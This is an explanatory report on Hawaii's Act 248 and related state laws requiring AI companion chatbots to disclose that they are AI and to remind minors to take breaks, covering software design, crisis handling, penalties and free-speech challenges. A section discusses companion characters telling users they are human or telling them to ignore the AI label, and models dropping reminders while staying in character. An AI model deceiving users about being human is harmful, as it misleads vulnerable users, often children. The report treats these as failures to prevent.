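It is unclear exactly what New York's law bans. Levy reported that Gluck told the Associated Press the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "How did the exam go?" could be a polite follow-up or an emotional question, depending on the conversation.

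California's new law is less sweeping but also requires product changes. Besides the time limits, operators must turn off push notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, though a parent can turn both back on. According to Lecher, OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

An operator can apply these restrictions state by state or to minors nationwide. Applying them state by state leaves more features available to more teenagers, but the operator must know where each user is. New York's law depends on the user's physical location, so a billing address is not enough. A family from Honolulu visiting Manhattan would get New York's version during the trip.

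### What the common design costs users

The table compares Hawaii's minimum with the national design for a single 3.5-hour conversation. It assumes the software sends each repeated notice five minutes early.

| User | Least that Hawaii requires | National design |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, companion clearly AI | Nothing | Label, opening notice and one further notice |
| Adult, companion could pass for human | One notice | Label, opening notice and one further notice |
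| Known minor | Label | Label, opening notice and three break reminders |

If each message takes five seconds to read and close, the minor spends 20 seconds on them in three and a half hours. The larger drawbacks are the interruptions and the habit of closing messages unread. Hawaii's minimum, the label alone, avoids both, which is a fair argument for using only the label in a product available only in Hawaii.

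Gluck suggests that Washington's different intervals may lead some operators to show everyone the hourly notice, since they would not have to work out who is a minor. The adult in the table would then get four messages instead of two. None of the states compared here requires hourly notices for adults, and people who know that a companion is AI gain little from another reminder. A better compromise is to use the hourly interval when the evidence suggests that the user is probably a minor and the three-hour interval otherwise.

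### How the software decides

The software needs to know the user's age status and location, when the session started, and how long ago each kind of reminder last appeared. It keeps separate timers for the AI notice and the break reminder, and both keep running when the user pauses.

```
WHEN A SESSION STARTS
  age   = minor, adult or unknown
  place = the user's state, or unknown
  apply any feature and time limits for that age and place
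  IF this is the first session, or the user was away an hour or more
     set notice_clock and break_clock to 0
  display the permanent label and the opening notice
  set notice_clock to 0
  log the display

EVERY MINUTE DURING THE SESSION
  IF age is minor
     notice_due = notice_clock is at least 55 minutes
     break_due  = break_clock is at least 55 minutes
  ELSE
     notice_due = notice_clock is at least 175 minutes
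     break_due  = no

  IF a crisis exchange is under way
     IF notice_due, display crisis contacts with the AI notice
     keep any break reminder waiting
  ELSE IF break_due
     display the AI notice and the break reminder together
  ELSE IF notice_due
     display the AI notice

  WHEN the device confirms that a message appeared
     set the clock for each part of the message to 0
     log the display
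```

Here "minor" includes anyone the operator has reason to believe is under 18. Location affects only the limits applied at the start, so a mistake about a user's location does not cause the software to miss a notice. The five-minute margin lets the software wait for the companion to finish a reply before interrupting.

The 15-year-old in this example chats from 16:00 to 17:30, stops for dinner, and chats again from 17:50 to 19:30. The opening notice appears at 16:00 and the first break reminder at 16:55. The second reminder is due at 17:50, when the user returns, so the software can combine it with the new opening notice. The third appears at 18:45. The teenager sees four messages, each 55 minutes apart, which satisfies all three ways of counting Hawaii's hour. Under California's current rule, it is also unclear how long a pause must be to restart the three hours.

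The log of notices should record the time, the version of the wording, the age status the software used and the device's confirmation. It does not need to include any of the conversation. Hawaii's Act does not require this log, but an operator without one would struggle to show that a particular user saw a particular message.

The operator must count crisis referrals for the annual reports that Hawaii requires from 2028. Each report covers the preceding calendar year, so the operator has to start counting on 1 January 2027 to have a full figure for the first one.

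### Why the timer belongs outside the language model

An operator could instead instruct the language model to remind minors every hour. This is easy to set up but much less dependable because of how these models work.

A language model has no clock, so it can calculate elapsed time only if the software supplies the time with each message. It also usually runs only when the user sends something. If the hour passes while a teenager spends ten minutes reading a long story, the model can't produce the reminder until the teenager sends another message.

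This problem is worse in long conversations, which are the only ones where an hourly reminder appears. Once a chat exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the software has to drop or condense earlier parts, which may include the last reminder. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

A model's output also varies. If a model gives a correct reminder 98% of the time, it has about an 82% chance of getting ten in a row right. At that rate, if 10,000 minors were each due two reminders in an evening, about 400 would be missing or wrong. A model playing a devoted girlfriend might do worse, because the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the instruction to suggest a break.

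A timer can fail too, for instance if a server goes down or a child changes a phone's clock. The operator can prevent the second problem by using the server's time. Engineers can test a timer by moving a test clock forward and checking that the exact message appears. Tests of a model can only estimate how often it complies, and the operator has to repeat them after every change to the model.

In Oregon, the app's interface can probably show the disclosure and reminders. The operator must "cause the artificial intelligence companion" to disclose and remind, and Oregon defines the companion as a system, which naturally includes messages from the interface. A small legal doubt remains because the wording could be read to require the character itself to give them.

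The software should also tell the model when a reminder has appeared, so that the model's next reply doesn't contradict the reminder or end with a question that keeps the user typing.

### Voice, several devices and background use

On a voice-only device the notices have to be spoken, which New York expressly allows. After the companion finishes speaking, the app should play a fixed recording in a different voice so that listeners can tell the notice from the story.

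Voice calls on a phone are harder because the user can't see the label when the screen is off. An operator that relies on the label in Hawaii should treat a call as voice-only once the screen turns off, and give known minors the spoken hourly reminder that the national design already includes.

The timers should track use by account rather than by device. A child who chats for 35 minutes on a phone and then 35 on a tablet would never reach an hour on either device's timer. An account timer would send the reminder after 20 minutes on the tablet. California's daily limit requires a shared timer anyway, because the operator has to add up a child's use across its chatbots.

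If a user leaves a chat open and switches to another app, they won't see a reminder on the hidden screen, so the software should not count it as displayed. It should hold the reminder until the chat returns to the front. Sending a push notification instead would be a mistake because it could draw back a teenager who had already left, and California will require push notifications to be off by default for children.

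### Translation and screen readers

Notices should be in the language of the conversation. An operator should write and check each translation in advance, because a model that translates the notice on the spot may soften it or leave part of it out. If a user switches between English and Ilocano, the app can display both versions. If a language has no checked translation, it is safest to show the notice in English and in the language the user chose for the app. That is a weak solution for a child who reads neither language well, so the operator should add translations for the languages its users speak with the companion.

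Screen readers read a screen aloud, usually for people who are blind or have low vision. Their users may hear a permanent label only when they move to that part of the page, even though it is always visible. The label should therefore be text, not an image, and should come before the messages in the reading order.

For timed messages, a web page can mark an area where the screen reader announces new text automatically. The reminder should play after the screen reader finishes its current sentence, without moving the user's cursor. It should also stay on the screen until the user closes it, because a message that fades after four seconds may disappear before the screen reader reaches it.

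### Characters that contradict the label

A character that says "Ignore the banner, I'm real" undermines a correct notice. Hawaii's Act does not forbid this outside a crisis, but the strictest common rule does. Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, including when asked, and from generating anything that conflicts with the notice. California's new law also covers claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, but only when they are made to children.

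Washington's rule has no exception for fiction. A companion playing a ship's captain may have to avoid saying "I am a human being", even in a story where nobody would believe it. To limit the damage to the story, an operator can block direct claims about what the speaker is but let the captain talk about the voyage. If the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, the companion should leave the role and say that it is AI.

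Instructing the model not to claim to be human will prevent many such claims but not all. The operator can also filter each reply before the user sees it and replace any that claims to be human or dismisses the notice. The filter adds a short delay and will sometimes block innocent lines, such as a character quoting someone else. Since the laws require only reasonable measures, the operator can make the filter stricter for minors and accept a few awkward replies in their chats.

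### A reminder that falls due during a crisis

Suppose that 54 minutes into a conversation, a 16-year-old in Washington writes about wanting to die. The usual reminder to take a break would soon appear, and it could feel like a dismissal. Skipping it would breach Washington's hourly rule, which has no exception for a crisis.

The AI notice and the break reminder can be sent separately. The AI notice can go out with a referral: "You are talking with AI, not a human. To reach a person now, call or text 988." This meets Washington's one-hour requirement, which does not include a break reminder. The break reminder can come later, because in Hawaii the label satisfies the duty on its own, and the three-hour intervals in California and Oregon leave about two more hours. A voice-only device cannot show a label, so in Hawaii its spoken message should suggest leaving the chat to call a person, which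 also serves as the break reminder.

The app should display crisis contacts as soon as the user mentions suicide, without waiting until a notice is due. It can also hold back the break reminder at even weak signs of a crisis, because giving a teenager the reminder late is less harmful than telling a distressed teenager to take a break.

California's one-hour limit will be harder to handle because the law has no express exception for a child in crisis. The companion may have to stop mid-conversation unless a parent has changed the limit. The operator can leave the crisis contacts and a button to call 988 on the screen after the chat closes. It should also warn the child a few minutes beforehand, which it can do in the 55-minute reminder.

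### How ChatGPT and Character.AI compare

ChatGPT's break reminder would not by itself meet Hawaii's second option, because OpenAI announced no interval for it and did not state in its sample message that the conversation was artificial. Without that disclosure, the message would also fall short in California and Oregon. The reminder exceeds Hawaii's requirements in one respect, because users had to choose to keep chatting.

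ChatGPT may not be an AI companion under Hawaii's definition, and if it is, OpenAI could comply with a label. California's definition is broader, so it is more likely to cover ChatGPT. If California's new law applies to ChatGPT, a prompt that a child can close will no longer be enough, and the conversation will have to stop after an hour by default.

Character.AI has ended open-ended chats for minors, so a minor it correctly identifies has no such chat in which to receive Hawaii's notices. This policy also suits New York's new law better than any reminder would, provided the company restricts users whose age it has not established. The company must still give adults a notice every three hours, in New York now and in Washington from January.

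## Enforcement and possible legal challenges

An operator that fails to give a required notice violates Hawaii's general consumer law, and the state can seek between $500 and $10,000 for each violation. Private individuals cannot sue over the violation. As of early December 2026, neither of the state's two enforcers appears to have brought a case under Act 248, and no company appears to have challenged the Act in court.

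### How a missed notice becomes a violation

Subsection (f) of the Hawaii Legislature's final text makes any violation of the Act an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2. Other sections of chapter 480 set the penalties, so the Act does not specify any amounts.

Because of this link, the state does not have to show that a child was fooled, that anyone lost money or that the operator meant to break the law. Subsection (f) covers "any violation", so an operator cannot argue that a breach was only technical. That argument has helped a lender. The case notes to section 480-2 in the Hawaii Revised Statutes include a federal decision that failing to give a properly dated cancellation notice, a technical breach of the Truth in Lending Act, did not automatically violate section 480-2. For a missed break reminder under Act 248, the state must still prove that the product is an AI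 companion, that the operator knew or was reasonably certain that the user was a minor, that the operator showed no permanent label, and that an hour of continuous interaction passed.

The attorney general and the director of the Office of Consumer Protection can each bring a case. The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report records the deletion of a clause that expressly authorized both to enforce the Act, but both keep that power because section 480-2 already names them. The Office of Consumer Protection had asked for the link to chapter 480 in February for this reason, in the packet that opens with testimony from the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs. Because their powers overlap, the two offices have to agree on who takes each case. Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, a law firm's summary of a webinar with Hawaii officials, describes their working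 relationship as good.

Both can also ask a court for an injunction under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Injunction by attorney general* (2015). An order to repair a faulty timer may protect more children than a fine would.

### What a violation costs

Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Civil penalty* sets a fine of $500 to $10,000 per violation, counts each day on which a violation occurs as a separate violation, and does not cap the total. A court that finds a violation must impose at least $500.

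The last House draft would have let the state recover attorneys' fees and the greater of its actual damages or $1,000 per violation, with the $1,000 penalties capped at $1,000,000 per operator. The conference committee deleted these provisions, so the maximum for one violation is $10,000, with no cap per operator. The deleted cap might not have limited an operator's total penalties anyway, because the same draft made every violation an unfair or deceptive practice and preserved remedies under other laws.

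Suppose an operator relies on timed notices and its timer fails for one day, so 1,000 known minors each miss two hourly reminders. The total number of violations depends on what counts as one.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Minimum | Maximum | $1,000 penalty in the last House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed reminder | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 (capped) |
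| Each minor affected that day | 1,000 | $500,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The faulty timer, once per day | 1 | $500 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The Act does not specify how to count violations. Subsection (b) requires the operator to disclose to "the user", which suggests a separate duty to each minor and makes the third reading the weakest. The phrase "once per hour" supports counting each reminder separately, but an operator can argue that two failures with the same cause, on the same day and toward the same child, are one violation. Counting each minor once per day is a sensible middle position, but a court could choose either of the first two readings.

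In 2021, a Hawaii trial judge counted each of about 834,000 prescriptions for the blood thinner Plavix as a violation and imposed $1,000 for each. The state's lawsuit, which alleged deceptive marketing of the drug, appears in the case notes to the penalty section. The Supreme Court of Hawai'i later set the penalty aside and sent the case back, so the case shows how large per-violation penalties can become but doesn't settle how courts should count violations.

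The $500 minimum per violation matters more the longer a fault lasts. If the same 1,000 minors did not receive two reminders a day for 30 days, counting each reminder would produce 60,000 violations and a fine of at least $30 million. A judge who thought that excessive could not lower the minimum, but could count fewer violations or consider the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Most operators can avoid these fines by keeping a permanent label on the screen throughout, because missed reminders are then not violations.

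Two other rules could increase the total fines. According to another case note, when an owner breaks section 480-2 while acting for their own company, the court must fine the owner and the company separately. The founder of a small companion app could therefore face a second fine. In a case recorded in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the attorney general also sought up to $10,000 extra for each violation against an older person. That could matter for the general notice if a companion app misled retirees into thinking it was human.

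### The bar on private suits

Section 480-2 normally lets consumers sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but they cannot use it to sue over violations of Act 248. The act creates no private right of action, and nothing in it may "support a private right of action under any other law". Other Hawaii consumer statutes allow such suits. For example, *Penalties*, from the chapter on check cashing, also treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices but expressly lets aggrieved consumers seek the usual remedies.

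Despite the bar, families can still sue for negligence or wrongful death if the facts support a claim, because subsection (h) preserves duties and remedies under other laws. They probably cannot use the missed notice as the legal basis for the claim. It is less clear whether they can mention it as evidence of carelessness. An operator would object that this uses the Act to "support" a private suit, while the family would answer that the Act bars new rights to sue but does not exclude relevant facts.

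Under the House draft's stricter wording, "no person, including a consumer" could bring such an action. William Caron, testifying as an individual on 1 April, feared that this wording would shield companies even from claims under existing consumer law. The enacted wording is easier to reconcile with such claims. A consumer deceived by a company's advertising can still sue over the advertising without relying on Act 248.

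Supporters of private suits argued that the state would not bring enough cases. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said the bill placed the whole burden of enforcement on one state office with limited resources and competing priorities. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a former technology executive, testified that potential liability is a major consideration when companies decide whether to pay for safety changes. He also said that California, Washington and Oregon all allow private suits over chatbots, and that the industry had been neutral on those provisions.

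In February, Google asked the Hawaii Senate to delete subsection (f) of the bill's first draft because it believed the provision amounted to a private right of action. Subsection (f) of the Act now rules out private lawsuits, as Google wanted.

There is a reasonable case for the bar on private suits when it is applied to the notice duties alone. A missed reminder rarely causes a measurable loss, and terms such as "session" and "reasonable certainty" are unsettled, so private suits could produce large claims over small timing errors. Hawaii's consumer law also makes class actions fairly easy in one respect, because a federal appeals court held that class members do not each have to prove they relied on the deception.

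The case for barring private suits is much weaker for the rules on suicide and sexual content, where a breach can do serious harm. But the usual consumer remedy would have helped affected families less than its supporters implied, because a federal court has held that it does not cover personal injury. Legislators could have allowed private suits for serious breaches and left the state to deal with missed notices.

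### Money and staff for enforcement

In February, the Office of Consumer Protection asked legislators for a technologist who could explain to its lawyers how a system works, evaluate technical evidence and help draft targeted subpoenas. By 1 April, it had requested $450,000 from the state's general fund to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator.

Act 248 appropriates no money. Any funding would have to come through the state budget or from money the office already has.

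An investigator without technical expertise can easily find some violations by registering an account with a 15-year-old's birth date, chatting for just over two hours and recording what appears on the screen. Proving what a company knew about its other users is much harder. The state would need the company's age estimates, its notice logs and perhaps the companion's stored memories, as well as someone who could tell whether the records were complete.

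The office could also reduce disputes by adopting rules that define specific practices as unfair or deceptive, which it may do under the Hawaii Revised Statutes. A rule could specify how long a pause must be to end a continuous interaction or how large a label must be. That would help careful operators as well as the state, though writing such a rule also takes staff.

### Enforcement so far

Hawaii was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, but each filed its own suit in its own courts.

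The main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws and that OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Hawaii could bring a similar case under section 480-2 without using Act 248. That would avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is an AI companion, although the state would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive.

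*Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. The mother alleges that ChatGPT collected sensitive information from her children without parental consent. Her case is about data collection rather than missed AI disclosures or break reminders.

Hawaii has taken part in one action involving an AI companion company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Hawaii among 40 attorneys general who filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The coalition wants any sale of the business to protect children and users' private conversations. It warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

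A complaint about Character.AI's chatbot prompted Act 248, but the state cannot use the Act to penalize the conversations in that complaint because they took place before it became law. The Act would apply to a buyer that reopened companion chats to minors in Hawaii. A bankrupt company may have little money for penalties, which makes an injunction or conditions on a sale more useful.

### When the government may compel a notice

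The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to express the government's message, but it allows some required product disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under that decision, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. If a required notice falls outside that rule, a court may apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

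"This companion is AI, not a human" is a straightforward factual statement. The general notice is the part of the Act least vulnerable to legal challenge, because an operator must give it only when a reasonable person would otherwise be deceived.

The label for known minors is slightly more open to legal challenge, because an operator must show it even to a teenager who plainly understands that the companion is an AI. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California rule that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to disclose that they were unlicensed. The disclosure was factual, but the Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion and had imposed a heavy burden, including notices in many languages. A company could point to experiments in which nearly everyone recognized a chatbot without a label. Hawaii could answer that those experiments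 involved adults, that companions play human characters, and that one short line of text is a minimal burden.

The size of the label could also affect a legal challenge. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii, blocked a San Francisco health warning because it had to fill 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks. Act 248 sets no size, so an operator can comply with a small but readable line.

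In February the attorney general raised free-speech concerns about the draft's limits on what a chatbot could say, but not about its notices. In April the office told the House that the state had a strong interest in protecting minors from manipulative, deceptive or unsafe design. The office never publicly analyzed the notices, but its silence on them suggests that it thought they were defensible.

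### Whether "take a break" is a fact or advice

The hourly message includes a fact, that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human, and a recommendation to take a break. The recommendation can't be true or false, and it rests on the opinion that an hour is long enough, which a company may not share.

A company could therefore argue that the *Zauderer* rule does not cover the reminder and that strict scrutiny applies. The state would then need much better evidence than it has. Nobody appears to have published a test of break reminders in chatbots, and similar prompts on other products have had small effects. The permanent label would also hurt the state's case, because a court might ask why an operator can avoid suggesting breaks by displaying a label that doesn't mention them, if breaks are essential to protecting children.

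The state has a useful precedent, however. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required phone shops to tell customers about federal limits on radiation exposure. The notice ended with an instruction to consult the manual for information on using the phone safely. A factual notice can therefore include one practical instruction without becoming unlawful compelled speech. The comparison is imperfect because Berkeley's instruction was to look up more information, while Hawaii's is to stop using the product for a while.

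### Colorado's notices and Hawaii's deepfake law

The closest case, *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), concerns a Colorado law that required social media platforms to give minors information about the effects of social media on their brains and health. One option was a repeated pop-up that starts after an hour's use in a day. NetChoice sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado in August 2025. The state argued that the required disclosure was commercial speech and that the information was factual and not controversial.

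Judge William Martínez disagreed and blocked the requirement on 6 November 2025, before it took effect. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he found the requirement likely to fail strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim but wrote that Colorado could not pursue it "by compelling social media companies to speak its expressive messages" (quoted in the Denver Gazette).

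Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit, with support from 43 states and the District of Columbia. They argued that the law was justified even under strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). Digital rights groups opposed the state, calling the required message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" in a brief (quoted in MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). In August the state was still defending its notices as research-based information about the companies' own products (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026).

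Colorado's attorney general dropped the state's appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), an announcement by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law. The injunction therefore stands, but the Tenth Circuit will not rule on it. Other courts have only a trial judge's preliminary view to consider, and that view does not bind a court in Hawaii.

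NetChoice is challenging Minnesota's mental health warnings for social media, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. On 13 November 2026 it also sued New York over similar warnings, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes as state-scripted messages. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports. That law restricts access to social media for children under 16, which raises different issues from a compelled notice.

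Hawaii also lost a free-speech case in January 2026, when a federal court in Honolulu struck down the state's law against election deepfakes after a challenge by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law restricted deceptive altered media about candidates during election season. The court ruled against the law even though it allowed such media with a disclaimer.

That ruling is relevant because the same court could hear a challenge to Act 248, but it concerned very different speech. Political satire has the strongest constitutional protection, and a disclaimer can ruin the joke, while a notice on a companion app lets customers know what the product is. An operator might reply that a companion's dialogue is also creative expression and that interrupting it spoils the story. This argument is more persuasive against a reminder spoken in character than against a label at the edge of the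 screen.

### The state's best reply

Hawaii can argue that Act 248 forces almost no one to tell users to take a break, because an operator with a screen can choose the label instead, which states only a fact. Since the state could lawfully require the label alone, offering a second way to comply does no harm. Giving operators this choice makes the reminder easier to defend in court, but it also makes it a weaker protection for children.

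The reminder also differs from Colorado's notice in content. The operator chooses the wording, and the reminder makes no claim about brain development, depression or addiction, so a company can recommend a break without endorsing any scientific theory about its product.

This reply does not work for talking toys and other companions without a screen, because their operators cannot use a visible label. The maker of such a product would be in the best position to bring a challenge. Even if it won, most of the Act would probably remain in force. The Act is severable, so a court can strike down one provision or application without striking down the rest. The court could block the break suggestion for voice-only products and keep the spoken notice that the companion is AI.

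An operator that wants a federal judge to decide its First Amendment challenge would do better to sue before the state does, as NetChoice did in Colorado. In the drug-marketing litigation, the companies asked a federal court to stop Hawaii's lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. The Ninth Circuit refused in 2020 because federal courts generally do not interfere with a state enforcement case that has already begun. If the state sues first, the operator can still raise free speech as a defense in Hawaii's courts.

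### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

No federal statute appears to override state AI laws as of early December 2026. In late October, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, although President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves. Earlier attempts at a moratorium on state AI laws met strong resistance, including a letter to Congress from 36 attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

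President Trump's main step against state AI laws was an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so operators still have to comply with Hawaii's Act 248.

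The order exempts child-safety rules only in part. Under the order, the proposed federal law would not override lawful state protections for children, but the exemption does not cover the task force's lawsuits, and Congress is free to ignore it. If Congress adopted the exemption, it would probably cover the label and the break reminder, which apply only to minors. The general notice might not qualify because it protects users of every age. Hawaii could then lose the general notice, which is the easiest requirement to defend under the First Amendment, while keeping the one that is hardest to defend.

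A federal law on children's safety could also affect the Act, depending on whether it sets a minimum standard or replaces state rules. In November 2026, Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, led a coalition of 45 attorneys general in urging Congress to pass the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi Attorney General Lopez backs federal legislation for keiki online safety measures* (2026).
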